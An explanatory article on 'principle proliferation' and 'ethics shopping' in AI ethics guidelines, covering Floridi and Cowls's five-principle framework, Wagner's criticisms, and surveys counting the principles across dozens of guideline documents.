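# Principle proliferation and ethics shopping in AI ethics guidelines

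## What the two terms mean and where they came from

"Principle proliferation" and "ethics shopping" both concern the statements of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) that companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups began to publish in large numbers around 2016. Principle proliferation is the growth of overlapping sets of principles to the point where their number causes redundancy or confusion. Ethics shopping means choosing or revising ethical standards to justify existing conduct instead of changing the conduct to meet a public standard. Comparing the published documents is enough to establish proliferation, but shopping is harder to establish because it involves a motive and an order of events, which the documents rarely record.

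### The first wave of guidelines

An AI ethics guideline is a published document about how people should build or use AI, usually a list of principles and usually without legal force. A principle here is a short, general statement of a value to respect. Google's list of June 2018 has seven, among them "Be built and tested for safety" and "Be accountable to people". A committee of the UK House of Lords proposed five in April 2018, one of which would deny AI any "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". *An Updated Round Up of Ethical Principles of Robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019), a blog post, reprints both lists along with earlier ones, including Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and five principles for roboticists from a British research council in 2010.

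AI ethics guidelines existed before 2016, but most appeared later. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 such documents, 88 percent of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of them, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions 9, intergovernmental and supranational bodies 8, and non-profit organisations and professional societies 7 each. The rest came from other groups, including industry alliances, a federation of unions and a political party.

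Jobin and colleagues describe the documents as a response to public fears that AI would take jobs, be misused by malicious people, make decisions nobody would answer for, and spread bias unnoticed. Governments and international organisations appointed expert committees, often to write guidance. Jobin and colleagues also saw self-interest as a motive, since each issuer stood to gain from an ethics of AI that suited its priorities, and they noted the suspicion that companies were publishing principles to keep regulators away.

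Some of the lists in Winfield's collection clearly reflect the priorities of the organizations that issued them. Intel's advice to policymakers, from October 2017, opens with "Foster Innovation and Open Development" and includes "Liberate Data Responsibly". Two months later UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, asked for a "just transition" and a ban on attributing responsibility to robots. Women Leading in AI, a British group, wanted regulation modeled on that of the pharmaceutical sector. An issuer that promotes its own interests in its list is doing advocacy, which is not underhand and is not enough by itself to count as "shopping".

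Nearly all of these documents are soft law, meaning rules or recommendations that no court enforces. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on the legal options before the Council of Europe, gives recommendations, declarations, codes of conduct and certification labels as examples, and lists flexibility and speed among their advantages. A company that breaks its own AI principles usually faces no more than embarrassment, whereas breaking data protection law can lead to a fine. Soft law can later become binding, though. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, says such texts are likely to influence future regulation, which gives issuers a reason to care what they contain.

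Scholars trying to make sense of the lists turned to medicine for a model. Bioethics has worked for decades with four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in a textbook: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's power to decide for themselves) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) cautions that Beauchamp and Childress themselves hold that the four principles cannot guide action alone. Doctors and policymakers also need an account of how each principle applies in a given situation and how to balance them when they conflict. Bioethicists have long worked on such an account, but AI ethics had barely started on one in 2019.

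### How the glut got its name

An early complaint about disorder came in 2018 from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the independent body that advises the European Commission on ethics. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* described existing efforts as a "patchwork of disparate initiatives", called for a common framework, and added nine principles of its own.

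In January 2019, Whittlestone and colleagues opened their paper by remarking that recent years had seen "a proliferation of principles". They traced it from January 2017, when a Future of Life Institute conference produced the 23 Asilomar principles. The US arm of the Association for Computing Machinery issued seven principles at about the same time. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence followed in February, a group at the University of Montreal in November and the engineers' association IEEE in December. The Partnership on AI (an alliance of companies, academics and civil society groups), the House of Lords committee and Google all added sets in 2018. Whittlestone and colleagues treated the number of principles as background to their main concern, that the principles were too general to guide anyone and came into conflict as soon as somebody applied them to a case.

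In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, published that summer, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Josh Cowls, a doctoral student, reworded the phrase as "principle proliferation" and treated the quantity itself as the problem (Floridi and Cowls, 2019). They argued that if the various sets of principles are similar, each new one repeats the others, and if they differ significantly, readers are left confused about what ethical AI is. Either way, the people who draft laws, technical standards and best practices may lose time working through the growing number of declarations. The worst outcome, they thought, would be a "market for principles" in which organisations shop for the ones that appeal most.

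The documents do not always fit one side of the dilemma. Two lists can share headings but differ in what those headings require, leaving readers with both repetition and confusion. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, had reported both problems that May, complaining of "inconsistency and confusion" in one sentence and of redundancy in the next. The danger of shopping also needs more explanation if the lists agree, since shopping requires different options to choose from.

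### From choosing a place to choosing a text

"Ethics shopping" was already in print by then, with a different meaning. The European Group on Ethics used it in the March 2018 statement, after observing that some countries were passing laws on robots and self-driving cars while others had yet to address the matter. The Group warned that such regulatory patchworks could lead to ethics shopping and so to "the relocation of AI development and use to regions with lower ethical standards". In this sense, ethics shopping means choosing a jurisdiction for its laxer rules, much as a company might choose a tax haven.

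Ben Wagner, who directed a computing and privacy lab at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, took the term from the Group in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) but used it differently. He was writing about companies and governments that treat ethics as a soft alternative to regulation. In one example, he reports that a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company was acting, while avoiding any responsibility for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

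Wagner read the Group's warning as a criticism of the Commission's plan for AI ethics guidelines. That reading seems strained, because the sentence he cites is about uncoordinated regulation, and the European Commission (2018) announced on the day the statement came out that its guidelines would build on it. But his reading helped extend the idea of shopping from regulation to ethical frameworks. He went on to ask how anyone could tell "the many ethical frameworks out there" apart, and how to stop shopping or washing from becoming the default way of engaging with them. He does not define ethics shopping, and he treats it together with "ethics-washing", a word he credits to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018.

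Floridi supplied the definition a year later, and it concerns only the choice of texts. He calls the older sense, in which a company moves its research to a less demanding country, "a geographical variation" of ethics shopping. The two senses require different evidence. An investigator can show that a company chose a place by looking at where it works and what the rules there allow, but showing that it chose a text requires the history of that text. *Sobre “AI ethics shopping”*, a public explainer from OEIAC, Catalonia's observatory of ethics in AI, uses Floridi's sense and treats the export of unacceptable practices as a separate and more serious offence.

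### What has to be true for it to be shopping

Floridi classes ethics shopping as a malpractice. An organisation commits it by choosing, adapting or revising principles "from a variety of available offers" in order to fit them to behaviour that already exists, and so to justify that behaviour "a posteriori", when it could have measured new behaviour against public standards. The definition breaks into four conditions, each of them a question of fact:

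1. Several standards were on offer.
2. The organisation selected among them, or adapted or revised them.
3. The conduct came before the standard.
4. The organisation used the standard to justify that conduct after the fact, and did not change the conduct to meet it.

An invented lender can illustrate all four conditions. Since 2017 it has scored loan applicants with a model that nobody on its staff can explain, using personal data it buys from shops and phone companies. In 2019 a newspaper asks about its ethics, and its policy team collects the published lists of principles, which give it plenty to choose from. The team selects Intel's "Liberate Data Responsibly" and leaves out one of IBM's five principles, that people should be able to "easily perceive, detect, and understand" how a system decides. It takes fairness from the House of Lords and adapts it to mean putting every applicant through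 the same model. The lender then publishes its principles and tells the newspaper that its lending complies with them, but changes nothing about the scoring and data purchases it began two years earlier.

The lender would fall outside the definition if it had settled on its principles before acquiring the model, because the conduct would not have come first. It would also fall outside if it had kept IBM's principle and replaced the model, as Floridi recommends. A harder case is a lender that has always explained its refusals and in 2019 writes explainability down as a principle. Its list fits its earlier conduct as closely as the shopper's does, so a reader of the two web pages could not tell which firm had shopped. The firms differ in whether the standard could ever have changed their conduct, and outsiders learn that from drafts, minutes and later decisions, if at all. A collection of guidelines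 can establish the first condition, and a close comparison of texts may suggest the second, but neither provides evidence of the other two.

Floridi gives two reasons why shopping had become a risk. The first is the number of recommendations on AI ethics, which he put at more than 70 in two years, relying on Winfield's post and an inventory by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The search by Jobin and colleagues gives a similar figure of 74 (88 percent of 84). The second reason is that organisations felt pressure to produce their own declarations so as not to appear left behind, which added to the supply. These reasons explain why organisations might be tempted to shop, but in his discussion of shopping Floridi names none that did, and writes only that private and public actors "may shop".

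The harm he describes falls mostly on outsiders. When each company writes its own standard, customers and regulators can hardly tell whether two companies follow the same principles in building AI. That makes it harder to compare companies or hold anyone to account, and it reduces competition between firms.

### Bluewashing, lobbying, dumping and shirking

Shopping is one of five malpractices in Floridi's article, and the invented lender can illustrate the other four. It would be bluewashing, Floridi's name for what most writers call ethics washing, if it advertised its model as fair without evidence or set up a powerless advisory board for show. It would be lobbying if it cited its principles to legislators as a reason to delay or weaken a credit-scoring law. It would be dumping if it trained the model abroad in ways that would be unacceptable at home and then imported it. It would be shirking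 if it took less care over complaints from poor districts because it mistakenly thought the effort would bring less return there.

Shopping and bluewashing combine easily. A firm picks the principles that best fit its current practice, publicises them widely, and presents its products as ethical on that basis, at low cost and with no real improvement. Each can also occur alone. A firm might adopt somebody else's demanding code word for word and lie about following it, which is bluewashing without shopping. Or it might shop for a flattering list of principles but describe its own conduct accurately.

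Later writers have not always kept to this distinction. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies "ethics-washing" to cases where ethics serves a firm's reputation but does not bind the firm. It also discusses under that heading how companies favour words such as "safety" and "trust" over the more disruptive language of justice. Choosing the more agreeable vocabulary is close to what Floridi means by shopping. Evidence that scholars have classed as washing may therefore also bear on shopping, and must be sorted case by case.

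### If all the lists agree

Floridi argues that organisations can mix and match principles even from lists that largely overlap, because loose wording and repetition leave room for "interpretative relativism", in which the same terms can be interpreted in different ways. This is his reply to the objection that shopping among such similar lists is pointless. The objection applies particularly to Floridi because he and Cowls found so much overlap among six prominent sets that they condensed them into five principles. He concedes that much of the diversity in the market is a matter of wording.

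An argument from Whittlestone and colleagues supports that reply. Everyone may agree that fairness is important but disagree deeply, for political reasons, about what it is. People accept phrases such as "the benefit of humanity" because they commit nobody to very much. Whittlestone and colleagues also cite Clouser and Gert's older complaint from bioethics that the principle of justice leaves each person to decide what is just. The lender could accept "fairness" from any list and still be free to choose between applying one rule to every applicant and approving men and women at equal rates.

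The reply succeeds, but the lender can still shop among readings of a shared word. The number of lists then matters little, since a single list with "fairness" on it would leave the lender nearly as free as seventy would. This fits badly with a definition whose first condition is a variety of standards on offer, and it also raises a problem for the cure.

### One public standard, or six tests

Floridi's proposed remedy is a clear, shared and publicly accepted standard. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI*, the guidelines ask that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and add seven requirements and advice on putting the principles into practice. Floridi, who disclosed that he belonged to the group, considered them the closest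 thing the EU had to a comprehensive and authoritative standard. He and Cowls later credited them with influencing the OECD recommendation that reached 42 countries. Because anyone in the EU could now adopt the guidelines, a firm that still wrote its own would stand out. Floridi claimed only that shopping should become "more obvious if not more difficult".

A common text should help prevent firms from mixing and matching lists of principles. It also helps prevent them from picking their own reading of "fairness", but only to the extent that the text is specific.

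Wagner had distrusted the same project before it produced anything. The Commission meant to base its guidelines on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not just call for those rights to be implemented, since nobody can go to court over a breach of an ethical guideline. He also noticed that the European Group's principles, on which the guidelines were to build, add sustainability but omit freedom of assembly and cultural rights, so even an official list involves choices that need to be justified.

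His own proposal is a set of conditions on how an organisation arrives at its commitments and answers for them, whatever the text. To count as "thick" rather than "thin", an approach should meet six minimum criteria:

1. It involves all relevant outside stakeholders early and regularly.
2. It has a mechanism for independent external oversight, which need not be public.
3. Its procedures show openly why the organisation took its decisions.
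4. It keeps a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for selecting some values and rights over others.
5. It does not let ethics stand in for fundamental or human rights.
6. It makes clear how the commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

The fourth criterion bears most directly on shopping. The invented lender would fail it because it has no reason for dropping IBM's principle that it would be willing to publish. Oversight and open procedures would also leave a record that an outsider could use to work out whether the conduct or the standard came first. Applying the criteria takes work, because somebody has to examine each organisation separately. Wagner found that neither DeepMind's efforts nor the Commission's guidelines addressed many of the six. An organisation could subscribe to a public text and accept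 oversight of how it interprets that text. It could also decline both, because neither the guidelines nor the criteria are binding. Wagner wanted the Commission, which was hinting at stricter regulation, to specify when legislation would follow and what it would look like.

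## How Floridi and Cowls reduced 47 principles to five

To deal with principle proliferation, Floridi and Cowls compared six prominent sets of principles, 47 principles in total, and concluded that five were enough to cover them all. Four are the bioethics principles of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added the fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?).

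### The six documents and the count

Floridi and Cowls considered only documents that were no more than three years old and concerned AI and society as a whole, which ruled out guidance for a single industry. Each document also had to be highly reputable, meaning the work of an authoritative organisation with many kinds of stakeholder and at least national scope. The six they chose were the Asilomar principles, the Montreal declaration, the second version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), the House of Lords committee's principles, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI.

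The third criterion excluded every list that a company had written for itself, including Google's. Companies contributed to the sample only as participants in broader bodies. Any agreement among the six documents is therefore not agreement among companies' own lists, where ethics shopping is most suspected.

Floridi and Cowls give the total without a breakdown, but the originals add up to it:

| Document | Principles listed | Principles counted | Headings covered, out of five |
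|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Montreal, 2017 draft | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| IEEE, second version | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| European Group on Ethics | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| House of Lords committee | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Partnership on AI | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 57 | 47 | 27 of 30 |

Five of the ten omitted principles were Asilomar's "research issues", which Floridi and Cowls thought too closely tied to the practicalities of AI development. Leaving these out did little to make the five-principle framework look like a better fit. The first, as reproduced by LegiScan, a database of American legislation, calls for "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence" and would have fitted easily under beneficence. The other five were tenets of the Partnership on AI that Floridi and Cowls read as the organisation's aims for itself. Some plainly are, such as creating a culture of cooperation among AI scientists.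 But the *Tenets* also include the belief that AI research and development should be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders", which another reader might have kept.

The total also depends on how the drafters numbered their lists and when the count was made. The Partnership's sixth tenet counts as one principle but contains five separate commitments, from protecting privacy to opposing uses of AI that violate human rights. Montreal's seven values came from an experts' draft. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders then discussed the draft in 15 workshops, and the final declaration has ten principles. The IEEE's later edition has eight, according to the list in Digital Watch's *Ethically aligned design*. With these later versions, the total would have been 53.

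### What went under each heading

Beneficence appears in all six documents. The IEEE wants designers to "prioritize human well-being", while the Montreal Declaration refers to "the well-being of all sentient creatures". An AI system that made factory farming cheaper could satisfy the IEEE's wording but violate the Montreal Declaration's.

Non-maleficence covers privacy, which five of the six sets include. It also covers Asilomar's warnings about an AI arms race and about systems that recursively improve themselves. Floridi and Cowls say the documents don't make clear who should refrain from harm, the people developing AI or the technology itself ("whether it is Frankenstein or his monster").

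The principle of autonomy combines a concern for people's freedom with a limit on machines. The Montreal Declaration calls for AI development to promote the autonomy of all human beings, while the Lords committee would deny AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive them. Floridi and Cowls connect the two through what they call "meta-autonomy", which means that people should decide which decisions to hand over and should be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

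Justice has perhaps the widest range of meanings. The Montreal Declaration calls for eliminating discrimination, and the Asilomar Principles call for shared prosperity. Only the European Group wants to defend solidarity, including social insurance, against pressure from detailed data on individuals. An insurer that used AI to charge each customer exactly according to risk might avoid discrimination, on one common view of it, and still undermine the risk pooling the Group wants to protect.

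The terms for explicability include "transparency", "accountability", "intelligibility" and, from the Partnership, "understandable and interpretable". These terms mean different things, since a company can accept liability for a system that nobody understands, or publish a system's code without making anyone accountable for it.

Floridi and Cowls summarise the result in a table showing which of the five principles they found in each document. Four documents have all five, the Partnership's has four and the IEEE's has three, so 27 of the 30 cells are filled. Going by their text, the Partnership's document lacks autonomy, and the IEEE's lacks autonomy and justice.

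### The case for explicability

The bioethics principles assume a doctor who treats and a patient who receives treatment. With AI, Floridi and Cowls argue, "we" could be either, because a small fraction of humanity develops technologies that are changing almost everyone else's life. Those technologies are also unintelligible to all but experts, at best. The other four principles therefore depend on explicability:

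- For AI to do good and avoid harm, people must be able to understand what good or harm it is actually doing.
- For AI to respect autonomy, people who decide whether to delegate a decision must know how the AI would act in their place.
- For AI to be just, people must know whom to hold accountable after a serious failure, and that requires understanding why it happened.

This shows that explicability is useful to the other four principles, but it is less clear that it has to be a separate principle alongside them. The European Group reasoned in much the same way and put transparency and predictability under autonomy, arguing that without them users could not intervene in a system or shut it down. Floridi and Cowls also classified the Group's statement inconsistently. The journal article lists its contribution to explicability as "transparency", but their 2018 paper, *Prolegomena to a White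 Paper on an Ethical Framework*, had listed it as "accountability", which, unlike "transparency", appears in the title of one of the Group's nine principles.

Whittlestone and colleagues point out a harder problem with explicability: it can get in the way of the good it is supposed to enable. Some algorithms diagnose medical conditions more accurately than doctors and could save lives, even though their decisions can't always be fully explained. The Lords committee rejects any system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation". A hospital that followed this rule strictly might have to withhold the more accurate diagnosis. Whittlestone and colleagues think everyone using such an algorithm might agree that it was worth having if its benefit and accuracy were high enough.

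The example also exposes a gap in the argument that explicability enables beneficence. A hospital can find out whether a diagnostic system does good by comparing its diagnoses with what turns out to be wrong with the patients, without knowing how the system works inside. Accountability still matters, since somebody has to make that comparison and answer for the errors. But a hospital can provide accountability without intelligibility, the other half of explicability, and the patient in the example may need accountability much more.

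Such conflicts need not be permanent. Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs from tensions that arise only because of current technology or social arrangements, and they mention research that tries to make accurate models easier to interpret. They object that a list of principles does not help anyone decide what to do in the meantime. They note that Cowls and Floridi acknowledged a general tension between capturing AI's benefits and limiting its harms, but did not discuss specific tensions in detail or how to resolve them.

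### Agreement or broad headings

Floridi and Cowls call the overlap between the six sets "impressive and reassuring" and write that their five principles capture all 47. The result is less impressive if any principle would have fit, and lists from outside the sample can help to check this. Intel's "Foster Innovation and Open Development" would go under beneficence, and UNI Global Union's "just transition" for workers would go under justice. Both would fit the framework, although a chip maker and a federation of trade unions want quite different things from governments. Headings this broad are useful for organising a discussion, but fitting two lists under them is weak evidence that the lists' authors agree.

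The sorting also left a lot to judgement. Four of the headings came from bioethics, and the article neither lists where each of the 47 principles went nor mentions a second reader checking. Some principles are hard to place. The Lords committee's second principle requires "intelligibility and fairness" (UK Parliament, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, 2018), so it belongs under two headings. The committee's fourth would give citizens a right to education so that they can flourish alongside AI, which could fall under beneficence, autonomy or, as in the 2018 *Prolegomena*, justice. The table shows Montreal as covering explicability, but the article quotes nothing from Montreal on it. Of the Montreal draft's seven values (well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility), responsibility comes closest to explicability, and the article quotes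 Montreal's wording on responsibility under non-maleficence.

In their favour, Floridi and Cowls did not fill every cell they could have. They left the IEEE's cells for autonomy and justice blank, although a generous reader could have found both in its principle on human rights. They also had their five headings before they added the sixth document. The *Prolegomena* covers 44 principles from the other five documents, and the Partnership's three then fitted without a new heading, though three principles are not much of a test. Floridi and Cowls also warn that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things.

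Even real agreement might be shallow. Whittlestone and colleagues could not tell whether many groups had independently reached the same view of what matters, or had read similar papers and built on one another's work. The groups did read some of one another's work. The European Group's statement, for example, cites the Montreal declaration, which had appeared four months earlier. The Asilomar list effectively included only principles that had broad agreement. The Future of Life Institute reports that at least 90 percent of the conference participants supported each of the 23 principles. Drafting of this kind tends to remove whatever people would argue about, so the resulting lists are likely to look alike.

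### The three later adopters

Three more rows in the article's table have marks for all five principles. They cover AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI, the EU expert group's guidelines, and the OECD's recommendation. The article also discloses that Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the EU expert group, and that Cowls was AI4People's rapporteur, which counts against reading the three rows as independent confirmation.

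The AI4People row compares the framework with itself. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) came out before the journal article and contains the same synthesis of the same six documents, largely in the same words. The *Prolegomena* was already part of the AI4People project. Floridi and Cowls write that the EU guidelines largely adopted their framework and in turn influenced the OECD. If so, the three rows record one line of influence and are not independent findings.

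The mark for beneficence in the EU row is debatable. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists the expert group's principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence is not among them, but the seven requirements that accompany them include societal and environmental well-being, which may explain the mark.

Floridi and Cowls hid none of this, and adoption by the EU was a success for people who wanted a common standard. Adoption is evidence of influence, though readers can easily take it as evidence of more. A blog post that recommends the five principles for generative AI, *MIT* (2026), says the table shows them in nine frameworks, as if all nine had equal weight. The group of authors was also small. Effy Vayena co-wrote both the AI4People report and the survey of 84 guidelines, although the survey used a different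 method. The journal article's acknowledgements list Facebook and Google among the funders of Floridi's work.

Floridi and Cowls concede that their original sample was also geographically narrow. All six sets of principles, which date from 2017 and 2018, came from initiatives with global scope or from within Western liberal democracies, so the "unified" framework covers only a handful of mostly Western texts. Floridi and Cowls single out China as an important absence and say that the framework should take in a wider range of regions and cultures.

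### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt, a colleague of Floridi's at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts that the principles of AI ethics have come to resemble those of medicine. He doubts that they can be as effective, because medicine supports its principles with four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they owe patients a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. Private developers and their employers owe that kind of duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals forced reform. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition from which to learn what a good developer does.

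Ethics committees, detailed codes and other tested methods also help medicine turn principles into decisions. Mittelstadt argues that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the rules people derive from it, because each step from the general to the particular involves a new choice that needs its own justification. Finally, a doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a computing association can do little more than expel a member, who can go on working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions.

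Mittelstadt finds that developers are left to specify words such as "fairness" as they see fit, which is a reason to doubt that a short common list can prevent shopping. None of this shows that Floridi and Cowls picked the wrong five principles, and Mittelstadt grants that principles have not fully succeeded in medicine either. He would add licences for developers of high-risk systems, starting with cases such as police facial recognition.

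Morley, Elhalal, Floridi and three co-authors responded to the charge of vagueness two years later in *Ethics as a Service* (2021). They argue that principles are a foundation, much like a constitution, and that nobody should criticise a constitution for being of no direct use in regulating medical appliances. The comparison is partly fair, but a constitution comes with legislatures and courts that settle what it requires, and Mittelstadt found such institutions missing.

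Morley and colleagues partly accept this. In earlier work they had examined tools for putting the five principles into practice, such as software that detects bias in data, and found almost all of them either too flexible or too strict. Strict tools don't account for context or for the lack of social consensus on how to apply a principle. Flexible tools allow ethics shopping again, because developers can choose whichever tool interprets a principle most conveniently for them. The invented lender could commit to explicability and then look for explanation software that makes its refusals sound reasonable.

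Morley and colleagues propose dividing the work between a company and an independent board with members from several disciplines. The board would negotiate an ethical code with people the company's systems might affect, set a procedure, provide a range of proven tools, and regularly audit the whole company's behaviour. Employees would define what each principle means for a given product, choose among the board's tools, and publicly document who made each decision, when and why. This record would also meet Wagner's demand for open procedures. Digital Catapult, a London organisation that works with AI start-ups, was running a partial pilot when the paper appeared. Morley and colleagues had not yet settled how to select the board, whether paying its members would create conflicts of interest, or who would decide to stop a harmful product.

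## What surveys of the guidelines found

Six hand-picked documents could not show what was in the many other guidelines that existed by 2018. Jessica Fjeld, who led a survey at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalled in an interview that early that year she felt as if she was hearing about "a new set of AI principles every other day" (Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, 2020). She could see that some vocabulary kept recurring, but not how similar the documents were. Several teams tried to find out by collecting guidelines and counting the principles in them. The 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich became a reference point for later ones.

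### How Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 documents

No single database of AI ethics guidelines existed, so Jobin and colleagues searched in stages, removing duplicates as they went:

- Four web pages that collected links, one of them Winfield's blog post, yielded 27 documents.
- Google searches for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", yielded 28. Ten came straight from the first 30 results for each phrase, three from articles among those results, and 15 from results further down, as far as the 200th.
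- The text and reference lists of the documents already found led to 17 more.
- Another 12 turned up while the team kept watch for new releases, until 23 April 2019.

To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related concept in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The team left out academic and legal texts.

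The 84 documents are not all independent of one another. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published three of them, and IBM, Intel and Microsoft published two each. Two are successive versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. The collection also includes all six documents that Floridi and Cowls compared, as well as the AI4People report, which synthesizes those six. A principle that AI4People took from the six is therefore counted again.

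### Eleven principles, none of them in every document

One researcher then coded the documents, labelling every relevant passage by theme so that themes could be counted across them. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those into 13 categories, then merged two of the categories into others, leaving 11.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Examples of what the category includes |
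|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | non-discrimination, inclusion, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | well-being, peace, common good |
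| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues saw an "emerging convergence" on the five most common principles, meaning that each appears in more than half of the documents. Privacy barely meets this threshold, and beneficence misses it by two documents.

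These results only partly fit the five-principle framework. Justice and non-maleficence are common, and explicability is well represented under transparency and responsibility, but beneficence and autonomy each appear in fewer than half of the documents. Beneficence had appeared in all six documents that Floridi and Cowls reviewed. The difference is probably due largely to the kinds of document surveyed. A broad declaration about AI and society is likely to mention the good of humanity, whereas a data protection office writing about personal data has less reason to.

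### The same names with different instructions

Counting names was only half of the survey. When Jobin and colleagues compared what the documents said under each name, they found substantial disagreement about all eleven principles, and it was of four kinds:

- **What the principle means.** "Responsible AI" is a common phrase, but few documents define responsibility. Some treat it as a question of legal liability, others as acting with integrity or blowing the whistle on harm.
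- **Why it matters.** Most of the arguments for transparency are about reducing harm and improving AI. Others are about meeting legal requirements or winning trust, and a few connect it with democracy.
- **What and whom it concerns.** Depending on the document, the people answerable for an AI system's decisions are its developers, its designers, "institutions" or the whole industry. The issuers even disagree about whether an AI system could itself be held accountable, as a person is.
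- **How to carry it out.** For privacy, some issuers propose technical measures such as collecting less data, others propose more research and public awareness, and others new laws or certificates.

Principles can also conflict with each other. Jobin and colleagues note that developers often try to reduce bias with larger and more diverse datasets, although respect for privacy and autonomy means giving people more control over their data. Suppose the invented lender finds that its model turns down too many applicants from a small minority because it has few records of them. More records might fix that, but the people concerned may not want to hand over their financial history, and if the lender lets them refuse, the model may stay unfair to them. The lender could cite a widely accepted principle either for seeking the records or for letting people withhold them. Documents also differ on harm.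 Some say AI must avoid it in all circumstances, while others accept some harm if someone has weighed it against the benefits.

The collection therefore shows both the repetition and the confusion that Floridi and Cowls complained of.

### Three more surveys

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020), Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen compared a much smaller set of 22 guidelines that he considered major, one more than in the preprint (Hagendorff, 2019). He left out most company policies, guidelines confined to a single topic, and national documents other than those of the EU, the United States and China. He marked an issue as present only if a guideline had at least a paragraph on it, unless the guideline was too short for that.

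Fjeld and four colleagues published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. They chose 36 prominent documents, a number small enough to display side by side, and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. (The match with Floridi and Cowls's 47 is a coincidence, since Fjeld's team was counting categories of its own.)

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the four surveys, analysed 200 documents from 37 countries. The mainly Brazilian team combined two existing inventories, AlgorithmWatch's (167 documents) and Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (90), removed duplicates and searched the web for more. Ten researchers divided up the first reading, and one person then reviewed all 200 documents to keep the classification consistent. They identified 17 groups of principles, six of which each appear in more than half of the documents. Almost all the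 documents (98 percent) proposed soft law and 4.5 percent proposed binding rules, with some proposing both.

The same few principle names rank near the top in every survey. The table shows the share of documents in which each team found four of them. Fjeld's figures are those that Corrêa and colleagues report.

| Survey | Documents | Transparency | Fairness or justice | Privacy | Accountability or responsibility |
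|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | 56% | 71% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 77% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Corrêa and colleagues found much the same leaders, together with a group that covers reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, at 78 percent.

### Why the percentages do not compare

The figures in the privacy column nearly double between one survey and another, but this doesn't show that concern about privacy grew that much, partly because the surveys sampled different documents. Jobin and colleagues included documents on narrow subjects, such as gender inclusion and automated driving, which Hagendorff's rules would have excluded. Guidelines that try to cover all of AI ethics naturally touch on more principles.

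The categories differ too. Jobin and colleagues count explainability as part of transparency, but Hagendorff lists it separately, with 10 mentions against 16 for transparency. Solidarity appears in 6 of 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey and in 11 of 22 in Hagendorff's, but Hagendorff had combined it with inclusion, which Jobin and colleagues had put under justice. Every document also has the same weight in the counts, although Hagendorff's table lists Microsoft's principles at 75 words and the IEEE's first edition at 108,092.

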